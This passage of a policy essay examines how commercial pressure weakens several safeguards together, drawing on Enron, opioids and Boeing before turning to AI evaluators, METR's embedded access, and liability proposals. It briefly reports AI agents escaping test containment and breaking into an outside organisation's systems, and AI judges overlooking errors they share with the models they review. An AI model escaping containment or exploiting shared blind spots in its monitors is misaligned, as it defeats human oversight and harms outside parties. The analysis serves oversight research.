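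Staff can also use their power against a safeguard. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which was supposed to put the company's mission before profit, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors brought him back and resigned. He returned within five days, and most of the directors left. The employees' motives included loyalty and doubts about how the board had acted. But many also expected to sell shares soon at a high price, and those shares would have been worth little if the staff had left.

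Scarcity gives experts more power to get what they want from a company. This supports the cultural safeguard when they value caution more than the company's success. Large share awards may gradually shift their priorities towards that success, because a delay would then cost money to the people best able to demand one.

### Can AI do the experts' work?

AI tools are already doing some of the work that evaluators lack the staff to do. A test of an AI agent can produce far more text than a person can read. In autumn 2026 the UK AI Security Institute released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to investigate. Anthropic also has an internal system that finds ways around its biological-weapons filters, and the system now does this as well as the outsiders the company pays.

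These tools may turn a shortage of people into a shortage of computing power, which money can fix more quickly. But the companies also have the most computing power and the newest models. Anthropic's success shows that automation can improve a developer's own testing, but an evaluator with a small budget may fall further behind.

If a developer's model has learned to overlook a certain kind of bad behaviour, an evaluator that uses that model as a reviewer may overlook it too. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for those models' capability. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved.

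Using a competitor's model as the reviewer should help, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Large, accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. Although the newest models may behave differently, and answering exam questions is not the same as reviewing an agent's work, three AI reviewers that agree should not count as three independent opinions.

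Human checks on a sample of the results can expose some shared errors, and Transect is designed to let evaluators compare an interpretation with the original record. These checks still require experts, though fewer of them.

Evaluators can also come to depend on the companies for resources. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British government biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). This help will probably allow the laboratory to do more. But if it comes to rely on the two companies' models or computing power, a change in the companies' finances or priorities could disrupt public research and their own safety work at the same time.

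## What the cases share and where they differ

| Case | Pressure | Safeguards it weakened | What held | Common cause or cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Fees and pay from one company | Auditor, stock analysts, directors | Journalists, independent researchers, investors betting against the shares | Common cause for these three; cascade for the lawyers, rating agencies and SEC |
| US mortgage securities | Competition for loans and fees | Lenders' checks, banks' use of loan inspections, credit ratings | Powerful risk officers at some banks | Common cause for these three; cascade for the capital rules |
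| Silicon Valley Bank | Political demand for lighter regulation | Bank rules and supervision | Nothing in time | Common cause, but only within regulation |
| Prescription opioids | Drug companies' drive for sales | Doctors' caution, guidelines, distributors' reporting, the DEA | Triplicate prescription forms in five states | Both, with the cascade starting at the FDA label |
| FDA review deadlines | Fees tied to speed | Some drug reviews and, at first, later monitoring | Companies' own trials | Common cause within one agency |
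| Covid-19 vaccines | Demand for speed in a pandemic and an election year | Lawsuits against manufacturers | The FDA's published standard, open meetings, later monitoring | Neither, since most safeguards held |
| AI policies and laws | Competition between developers and between countries | Promises to pause, time for testing, some EU and US rules | State safety laws, staff who spoke out | Both |
| AI experts | High pay at AI companies | Outside evaluators, universities | The UK AI Security Institute | Common cause, though politics explains more of the American weakness |

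Common-cause failures and cascading failures often occurred together. The pressure weakened the two or three safeguards most directly exposed to financial incentives, and others then failed because they depended on them.

Most of the safeguards that held, such as the triplicate forms and the investors betting against Enron, did not depend on the people under pressure. The banks' risk officers are an exception, because the banks paid them. Eight cases are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern fits the earlier calculation, in which a mediocre safeguard that the pressure did not affect was as useful as a good one that it weakened.

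### How one pressure reaches several safeguards

One pressure can weaken several safeguards most directly when they share a source of income. Enron paid its auditor and its directors, and gave business to the banks whose analysts rated its shares. Opioid manufacturers funded patient groups, hospital teaching and guidelines for doctors. Payments leave records, so this kind of influence is the easiest to document, which may make it look more common than it is.

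Safeguards can also draw on the same pool of staff. Opioid distributors hired away DEA employees, and AI companies outbid public evaluators and universities for the same researchers. There is better evidence that such hiring deprives an agency of knowledge than that it wins companies lenient treatment.

Sometimes a pressure can weaken several safeguards by distorting one measurement they all rely on. Investors and bank supervisors both relied on credit ratings, so inflated ratings misled both. Enron's audited accounts similarly misled the people who relied on them. Some safeguards were doing their job with bad information, even though from outside it can look as if they all gave way to the pressure. This could happen with AI too. California's safety law requires developers to publish and follow their own frameworks, so regulators, insurers and customers may all rely on the developers' own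 tests.

A political demand can spread from one safeguard to another without anyone being paid. The wish to reduce the burden on banks affected both the rules for Silicon Valley Bank and the way supervisors applied them. Concern about competitiveness helped to delay part of the EU's AI Act and became one of the main arguments against state AI laws in the US. Such demands are sometimes justified. The FDA, for example, was slow to review new drugs before 1992.

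Firms and courts also set standards by comparing firms with their rivals. Rating agencies matched each other's lenient assumptions, and judges decide what counts as reasonable care partly by what other companies do. Some AI safety policies let a developer weaken its safeguards if a competitor lacks them. When firms are all judged against each other, a whole industry can become less careful without any one firm standing out.

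People may also check less carefully because they know other safeguards exist. The SEC and Enron's lawyers both relied on the auditor to check Enron's figures. This can happen without outside pressure, but people who are short of time have more reason to trust somebody else's check.

### When extra safeguards backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the plants less secure.

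One reason is that a new component can itself cause a failure that disables all the others. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's example of jet engines. A spare engine can keep a plane in the air, but any engine can also explode or start a fire that destroys the plane. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures are of this kind. Suppose that each engine fails on one flight in 1,000. The chance of losing a plane with n engines is then roughly

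(n × 0.4 × 0.001) + (0.6 × 0.001)ⁿ

A plane can crash because an engine catches fire or explodes, or because all its engines stop. In 10,000 flights, a plane with one engine would crash about ten times, one with two engines eight times, and one with three engines twelve times. Boeing used this kind of analysis to decide that two engines would be safer than three or more on its 777. At a nuclear plant, the equivalent of an engine fire is a guard who secretly works for the attackers, and a plant that hires more guards is more likely to hire one.

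People also behave differently when they know they have a backup. Guards may be less alert if they expect their colleagues to notice an intruder, which Sagan calls social shirking. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. It crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that the fault went unnoticed partly because so many people were checking.

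Sagan's remaining mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. He uses it to explain the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, feared that cold weather would stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the rockets' joints. Four senior managers at first supported a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that each joint had a second ring. The cold affected both rings, and seven astronauts died.

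Sagan's argument shows that extra safeguards can backfire, but not how often they do. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out that nobody had published data on how strong these effects are. In Sagan's model of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead had each additional guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Total protection then rose well above Sagan's peak and never collapsed. With a 5% reduction, it rose to almost 100%. Bunn added that guards can also make each other more effective, because people who expect to win a fight are less likely to run away.

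Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested the three mechanisms in a computer simulation. Infiltrators could make a larger force less secure, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire, though it reduced the margin an infiltrator had to overcome. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence of how real guards behave.

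Of these cases, Enron provides the best evidence of shirking. Overcompensation may matter more for AI. A developer might release a more dangerous model because filters, monitoring and outside testers are in place. Those safeguards would then reduce total risk by less than expected.

### Slow drift towards the edge of safety

Safeguards can also weaken over years without anyone deciding to weaken them. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) described an organisation as moving within a space with three edges. If it crosses one, it goes bankrupt; if it crosses another, its staff have more work than they can do; and if it crosses the third, accidents happen.

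People constantly try small changes in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. Managers favour changes that save money, and staff favour changes that save effort. Together, these preferences move the organisation away from bankruptcy and overwork, and so towards accidents. A safety campaign pushes the organisation back, but only while the campaign lasts.

Layered safeguards make this drift harder to notice. If a crew skips one check on a well-protected ship, nothing happens, because the other protections still work. The crew's margin of safety depends on what people in other departments have skipped, which the crew cannot see. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. He traces the accident to separate decisions about the ship, the harbours, cargo, passenger numbers and schedules,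 each of which had made sense to someone trying to save money. He argues that if one cause had been removed, another would probably have set off an accident later.

Rasmussen also describes a common-mode failure across shipping. He writes that in the depressed market of the 1980s, competition neutralised both the insurers and the national authorities that were supposed to restrain shipowners, because strict insurers could lose customers and strict countries could lose ships to other registers. He says little about how he established this, but the mechanism resembles the competition between American bank supervisors before 2008.

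Rasmussen's model doesn't predict how fast an organisation will drift, and he developed it partly from accident reports, which leave out organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves. It fits the banks that let through rejected loans to keep a lender's business, and the report that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. It fits Enron and Purdue less well, because people there hid debts or planned a misleading sales campaign. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing from Rasmussen's work that the drift is predictable, so organisations can watch for early signs of it.

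### Could the economy, culture and the state fail together?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the idea of joint failure to society as a whole. They argue that the economy, culture and governments serve people reasonably well because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

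If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions would need people less. People without wages or the power to withhold their labour would also find it harder to steer institutions deliberately. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. People could eventually lose control of their future permanently without any AI system rebelling, because companies and governments would replace people for fear of falling behind rivals that do.

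Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems may not keep each other in check, because influence over one can be used to corrupt another. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to change both public policy and attitudes to smoking. Similar incentives to use AI also act on all three systems. Fixing a problem in one system can also move it to another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they come to depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes.

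The cases support the claim that influence spreads. Opioid money reached medical teaching, professional guidelines and Congress, and consulting fees affected the SEC's rules as well as audits. Credit ratings are also a good example of a burden moving elsewhere. Bank supervisors used them to decide how much capital banks needed, and so came to depend on agencies that depended on the banks.

The cases give weaker support to the premise that institutions treat people well because they need them. Mortgage lenders and opioid distributors relied on human staff and still did enormous harm, sometimes over employees' objections. Staff had power mainly when they were hard to replace, as at Google in 2018. AI could remove that power, but none of these cases shows what would happen then, because machines did not replace the people in any of them.

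The cases also don't show that a loss of influence would be permanent. Congress tightened the rules for auditors after Enron, and Purdue no longer exists. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that people achieved this with votes, lawsuits and economic power, which AI might erode. That is a fair answer, but it also means that past cases provide little evidence about permanence, the most alarming part of their argument.

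In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse and largely ignore resistance. He expects workers, voters and protest movements to fight back, and countries with different institutions to take different paths. The opioid crisis supports the last point, since Germany and the five triplicate states fared much better than other places. Resistance makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but it can fail. One of Jedlička's own examples is the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and he concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived.

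### Selection and hindsight

Most of these cases are well known because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often competition leads to disaster. If 90% of all industries are highly competitive, we would expect to find strong competition in about nine disasters out of ten even if it had no effect. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) study *Challenger*, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and Boeing's 737 MAX. They acknowledge that their cases establish how such failures work but not how often they happen.

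Comparisons that include successes are more persuasive than accounts that start from a disaster and look backwards. The studies of triplicate forms, bank risk officers and FDA deadlines all made such comparisons, but each covered only one or two safeguards, so we still have no good estimate of how often several fail together.

Hindsight can also make a single cause look obvious. Many people blame the *Challenger* launch on pressure to keep to the schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed the "normalization of deviance", in which engineers came to accept damage to the O-rings because earlier flights had survived it. Sagan blames misplaced trust in the second O-ring. Although investigators examined the accident closely, scholars still disagree about why managers approved the launch. We should expect at least as much doubt about what caused the mortgage crisis, which involved thousands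 of firms.

Barkett and colleagues suggest a test, usable before any disaster, for whether an AI company is revising its safety policy because it has learned something or because its standards are slipping. The revisions should follow new information about safety in the first case and competitors' actions in the second. Anthropic's revisions include both kinds. It dropped its sixfold safety margin because of problems with testing, but it added the exception for careless rivals because of competition. The test will often be hard to apply, because AI companies release models so frequently that almost any revision will come shortly after some competitive event.

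### Competition that rewards safety

Competition can make firms more careful if buyers can see how safe a product is. Commercial aviation is the usual example. Crashes make headlines, passengers avoid airlines they distrust, and a manufacturer with a dangerous plane can lose orders. Flying is very safe, but strict regulation and public accident investigations may be much of the reason.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this incentive can fail. As Barkett and colleagues recount, Boeing needed to compete with Airbus's new A320neo and chose to modify its old 737, which was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. It also spared airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings led to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed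 346 people.

Airlines could easily see how much they would save on training, but not the danger of relying on one sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration was poorly placed to correct this, because Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on its behalf and its managers overruled some of its own engineers. Competition therefore weakened the technical safeguard even though Boeing's customers had every reason to care about safety.

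Customers of AI companies can likewise compare prices and speed within minutes, but not the chances of a rare catastrophe. Competition will probably do more to reduce everyday faults, such as wrong answers, than to prevent disasters that no customer has yet experienced.

### Scandals that strengthen the law

A failure in one safeguard can lead people to strengthen another. Enron's collapse led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the AI incidents of 2026 made lawmakers more demanding. These cases are good evidence that safeguards do not always decline together.

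But reform tends to repair whatever failed most visibly. Congress restricted auditors in 2002, but did not pass a law to regulate rating agencies until 2006, when house prices were already peaking. Reform also comes only after harm that people can see and trace to a cause. People may then offset some of the gain by adapting to the safety improvements, as Rasmussen often found.

### What is different about AI

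Many AI specialists regard competition as a serious danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over several rounds, and the experts could read each other's reasons between rounds. Those who rated competitive dynamics gave it 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with the highest scores for any risk. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They put the chance at 7% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

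These figures measure what experts believe, not how often competition causes harm. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, competition was not among the five most common choices.

AI differs from the older industries partly in its pace. Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737 when the MAX was certified, while none of the leading AI developers is much more than a decade old. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023 and gave up that policy's central promise within two and a half years. Rasmussen wrote in 1997 that regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules. At that speed, even a regulator that resisted every commercial pressure could find its rules for AI out of date.

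The small number of leading AI developers could help, because regulators have fewer firms to watch and a handful of companies can agree on limits more easily than thousands of mortgage lenders could have. But one company's mistake can affect far more customers, and a government may hesitate to punish a company it cannot easily replace, as prosecutors had reason to after Arthur Andersen's collapse.

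Rivalry between states is harder to deal with. American bank supervisors competed for banks, but Congress had authority over all of them and abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision after the crisis. Nobody has that authority over the United States and China. International shipping is a closer comparison, because shipowners could move their vessels to another country's register, but the countries were competing for business rather than military power.

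The harm from AI is also difficult to measure. Researchers could eventually estimate the harm from mortgages and opioids using missed payments and official counts of overdose deaths. Barkett and colleagues note that engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, whereas it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning sign or normal. Some failures are obvious, such as what became known as the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their containment and broke into an outside organisation's live systems. But a developer can also become less able to predict or control its models without any such event, which would leave customers and regulators with little to react to.

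Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that people in AI safety are much more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, and that the leading developers employ large safety teams. Both make it less likely that everyone will share the same false confidence, as people did in Japan before Fukushima. They help less when people see the danger but lack the power to act on it, as Bowen found at Citigroup.

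## Arrangements meant to keep safeguards independent

Governments have often tried to make safeguards independent of the people they are supposed to restrain, usually by changing who chooses or pays the checker. Researchers have rarely been able to test such changes properly, and the best test so far is an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Random auditors in Gujarat

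Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chose and paid the auditor, much as Enron had chosen and paid Andersen. The rules already included protections that reformers often ask for. An audit firm could serve a factory for at most three years in a row, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence. Yet factories paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

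Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They randomly split 473 factories into two groups of about the same size and left one under the old rules. In the other group, they assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits. These colleges could never audit the factories, so they could not win business by being lenient. In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

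Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit when 59% did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system cut false passes by 80%. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary between factories). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports.

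Some firms audited factories in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the factories under the new rules. The difference therefore came from how the auditors worked, not from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone re-checks their readings. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for measurements. The experiment also lasted only two years and took place in one state, where the regulator was willing to punish polluters. Truthful reports would not have reduced pollution if the regulator had ignored them.

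3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the researchers promoted their findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency. When they published the study, they knew of no law anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of auditors like these. The reforms after Enron had not done so.

### Financial auditors after Enron

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act limited auditors' consulting work, made a committee of the company's directors responsible for hiring the auditor instead of its managers, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. But companies still chose and paid their auditors. Three former SEC chairmen had urged Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, and it declined.

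The evidence for the consulting ban is weaker than the Enron scandal might suggest. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined companies in financial trouble and found that auditors who earned more from consulting were no less likely to warn that a client might fail. However, an average over many clients can hide a few cases like Enron. The ban also left accounting firms with less consulting income to defend against the SEC, a benefit that this kind of study does not measure.

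The evidence for inspections is better. Some governments refused to let the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspect auditors in their countries, even when those auditors' clients sold shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the board could inspect. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Other differences between the countries may explain part of the gap.

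The oversight board gets most of its income from fees that listed companies must pay by law, so an accounting firm cannot threaten to take its business elsewhere. But KPMG hired several of the board's employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, which let the firm revise its files before the inspections. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle the SEC's charges over this and over cheating in training exams. The board also depends on political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it as part of a budget bill, though the provision did not survive in the Senate.

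### When rating agencies became easier to sue

In 2008 the three main rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge banks for their work in advance, so an agency would earn something even if the bank took the deal to a more generous rival. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier for investors to sue agencies over bad ratings.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) studied ratings of American corporate bonds before and after the Dodd-Frank Act. After the act, the agencies gave lower ratings, but not more accurate ones. More companies received a speculative rating and then did not default within a year, and investors reacted less to downgrades, apparently because they learned less from them. The change was greatest in industries where Fitch had a small market share. Becker and Milbourn had found that the two older agencies cared more about their reputations in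 those industries. After the crisis, agencies could protect their reputations most safely by being pessimistic, because few people sue over a rating that turns out too low.

The study compares periods before and after a financial crisis, and the crisis alone could have made the agencies more cautious. It also covers corporate bonds, whereas the worst ratings had been in mortgage finance. Still, it suggests a problem with relying on liability alone. Dodd-Frank increased the agencies' liability for one kind of mistake, and they seem to have responded by making more of the opposite kind. The auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, earned more only if their readings were accurate.

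Part of the new liability never took effect. The rating agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings in official offering documents, where the risk of lawsuits was highest. Issuers of new asset-backed securities had to include ratings, so the market for these securities stalled, and the SEC waived the requirement. The Senate had also passed a plan for a public board to assign agencies to new securities, which would have been much closer to the Gujarat system. Congress replaced the plan with a study, and the SEC never put the plan into effect.

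### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to its models, training and internal records. He compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic began doing this with METR the following month. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received desks, company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

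Anthropic chose METR but does not pay it. METR is funded by donations and accepts none from AI companies or from employees of frontier developers, though its research uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto publication. But Anthropic can demand the removal of information in certain sensitive categories, and it decides what belongs in them.

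METR has already used this last power in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose the removals and describe what was missing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, but they no longer have to rely on Anthropic's alone.

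METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, before it had people inside the company, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. There is no comparable record of what METR chooses to investigate or says to Anthropic in private.

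Critics doubt that this is enough. Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of these staff, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The comparison with bank supervisors is weakest on this last point, because a bank cannot withdraw its supervisors' access. Even so, examiners who knew about Washington Mutual's bad lending before 2008 did not stop it, because their agency would not use its powers, and METR has no such powers.

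Even if METR were perfectly independent, it would lack the kind of detailed rules that financial auditors check accounts against. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies rarely make claims about this risk that an auditor could prove wrong, so there is not yet much to audit, and Cotra thinks publishing the evidence is more urgent.

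Other evaluators have different ties to the companies. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6% from that of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The donors attached no conditions, and Transluce bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating its systems. But a researcher there could reasonably wonder whether a very damaging report would reduce next year's donations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. One of the evaluators it names is Accenture, a consulting firm that has a business partnership with Anthropic. This resembles Andersen's position at Enron, though nothing suggests that Accenture has been lenient.

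### The White House accord

The voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 spreads the idea of outside evaluation across the industry. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including any attempt to break into other systems.
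2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Several of the companies' practices already met parts of it (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

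Three of the four layers belong to the company, which also appoints the auditor for the fourth. Enron had much the same structure, with internal controls, a well-known auditor and an audit committee chaired by a professor of accounting. The accord may still help, because a team whose only job is to check controls will catch honest mistakes. It offers much less protection against a commercial pressure that affects the whole company.

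A system like Gujarat's would need a public body to assign evaluators, collect their fees from all developers and re-check some of their work. Forty-two audit firms took part in Gujarat in the first year, but very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so random assignment would make little difference. A common fund would still prevent a developer from rewarding or punishing its evaluator. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support these evaluators' funding, access and independence.

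### Making rivals share the cost of a disaster

No AI company could pay for a large catastrophe, so the threat of lawsuits does little to prevent one. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a company causes more damage than it can pay for, the other leading developers should cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. American states have a similar arrangement for insurance companies, in which the surviving insurers help pay the customers of one that fails.

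Suppose an accident at company A causes $50 billion of damage and A can pay only $20 billion. Its three rivals, B, C and D, must pay the other $30 billion. If the formula rates B as three times as risky as D, and C as twice as risky, then B pays $15 billion, C pays $10 billion and D pays $5 billion.

The rivals now have a financial reason to care about A's safety. If B thinks A has a one-in-100 chance of such an accident each year, B's expected cost is $150 million a year. A safety tool that halved the chance would save B $75 million a year, so B might give A the tool for free. Friedman also expects companies to agree on safety practices and audits, and suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to remove any doubt that such agreements are legal.

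A may be less careful if others pay. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals would pay nothing until A had spent everything it had, so A would lose no less than it does now. He adds that this rule might be unwise if A's bankruptcy would interrupt important safety work or let a less careful company buy its technology. In that case, the rivals could be required to pay sooner, and A could repay them over time.

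A more serious objection is that the scheme ties the companies together more closely. If D has only $4 billion, A's accident bankrupts D too, and B, C or the victims must bear the remaining $1 billion. B and C must also find the money just when they most need to check whether their own models have the same flaw. If they do, the next accident could come when everyone's reserves are gone. State insurance schemes work partly because there are many insurers and they usually fail for different reasons, but there are only a few leading AI developers and they use similar methods.

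The scheme could also weaken the liability it depends on. B, C and D would together save $30 billion if a court cleared A, so they would have a reason to help A's defence and to lobby for weaker liability laws. Without the scheme, a rival might be glad to see A lose. A yearly limit on each company's payments would make it less likely that several companies go bankrupt at once, but victims would wait longer for their money.

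Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States. A few rich companies might be able to pay for a disaster the size of Katrina, but they could not come close to paying for one the size of Covid-19. No country has tried the idea on AI companies, so any effect on their caution is a prediction.

### Looking for shared causes before an accident

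Engineers try to find common causes while they can still change the design. They list the combinations of failures that would lead to an accident, then check whether a single event could cause every failure in a combination. A flood might reach two pumps in the same basement, or one technician might set two gauges wrongly. Inspectors also walk through the finished plant, since drawings may not show that two separate cables run through the same duct. Many remedies are simple, such as moving a cable or assigning the two gauges to different technicians.

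To find dependencies that institutional safeguards share, people could list where each safeguard gets its income, staff, information and political backing, then mark whatever appears more than once. In Enron's case, the company itself would have been listed as a source of income for the auditor, the directors and the banks that employed the analysts. Most of those payments were public months before the bankruptcy.

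Here is a rough version for a leading American AI developer at the end of 2026.

| Safeguard | Income | Staff | Information | Political backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's safety team | The developer | AI experts | The developer's tests | The company's leaders |
| METR's embedded evaluators | Donations, plus free use of developers' models | AI experts | The developer's internal records | None required by law |
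| Federal testing centre | Congress | AI experts | Its own tests of models that developers share | The White House |
| California's regulators | State taxes | Civil servants, with outside AI auditors | The developer's safety framework and incident reports | State politicians |
| Courts | Public money | Judges, with AI experts as witnesses | Mostly the developer's documents | Constitution and statutes |

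The safeguards have different sources of income, so a developer could not weaken them all by withholding money. But nearly all of them need the same experts, and all of them need the developer's cooperation or its records to learn what a model can do. A new source of information, even an imperfect one, would therefore help more than another evaluator with the same access. Examples include protected reports from employees and compulsory reports from customers whose systems an AI agent has damaged.

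Entries that look different can also share a cause, so it helps to ask what event would affect several of them. A crash in AI companies' share prices would put pressure on the developer's safety budget. It would also reduce the donations that support evaluators such as Transluce, and it would lower California's tax revenue, which depends heavily on rich residents' investment gains.

This exercise does not measure how much each dependency matters, and a regulator may not want to write down its own. It would also have missed the main problem before Fukushima, which was a shared belief, because a list of budgets and staff does not show beliefs. To find shared beliefs, someone has to ask each safeguard's staff what they assume will never happen and compare the answers.

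### What independence costs

Independence usually costs money. The honest audits in Gujarat cost almost twice as much as the old ones, though much of the difference paid for measurements that auditors should have been taking anyway.

Requiring independence can also exclude experts, because the people who know most about a company often have ties to it. A strict rule against evaluators who own shares in a company, have friends there or used to work there would exclude many of the people who can evaluate a frontier model. Gyges wants METR to be both more independent and better staffed, and in the short run those aims conflict. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, has said that access alone does not make an evaluation credible, because evaluators also need the right skills and tests that others can repeat.

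New auditors also take time to learn about a company. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's work for a company, and found no sign that it became more likely when the auditor stayed for a long time. This is a good argument against the mandatory auditor rotation that the former SEC chairmen wanted, and Gujarat's three-year limit had not made its auditors honest either.

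Separating evaluators from engineers also slows learning inside companies. Engineers fix faults faster when the people who find them work nearby, which is one advantage of embedding evaluators. But evaluators with more access to a company's secrets may be allowed to tell outsiders less. Redactions like those in METR's report could keep other developers from learning about a danger they share.

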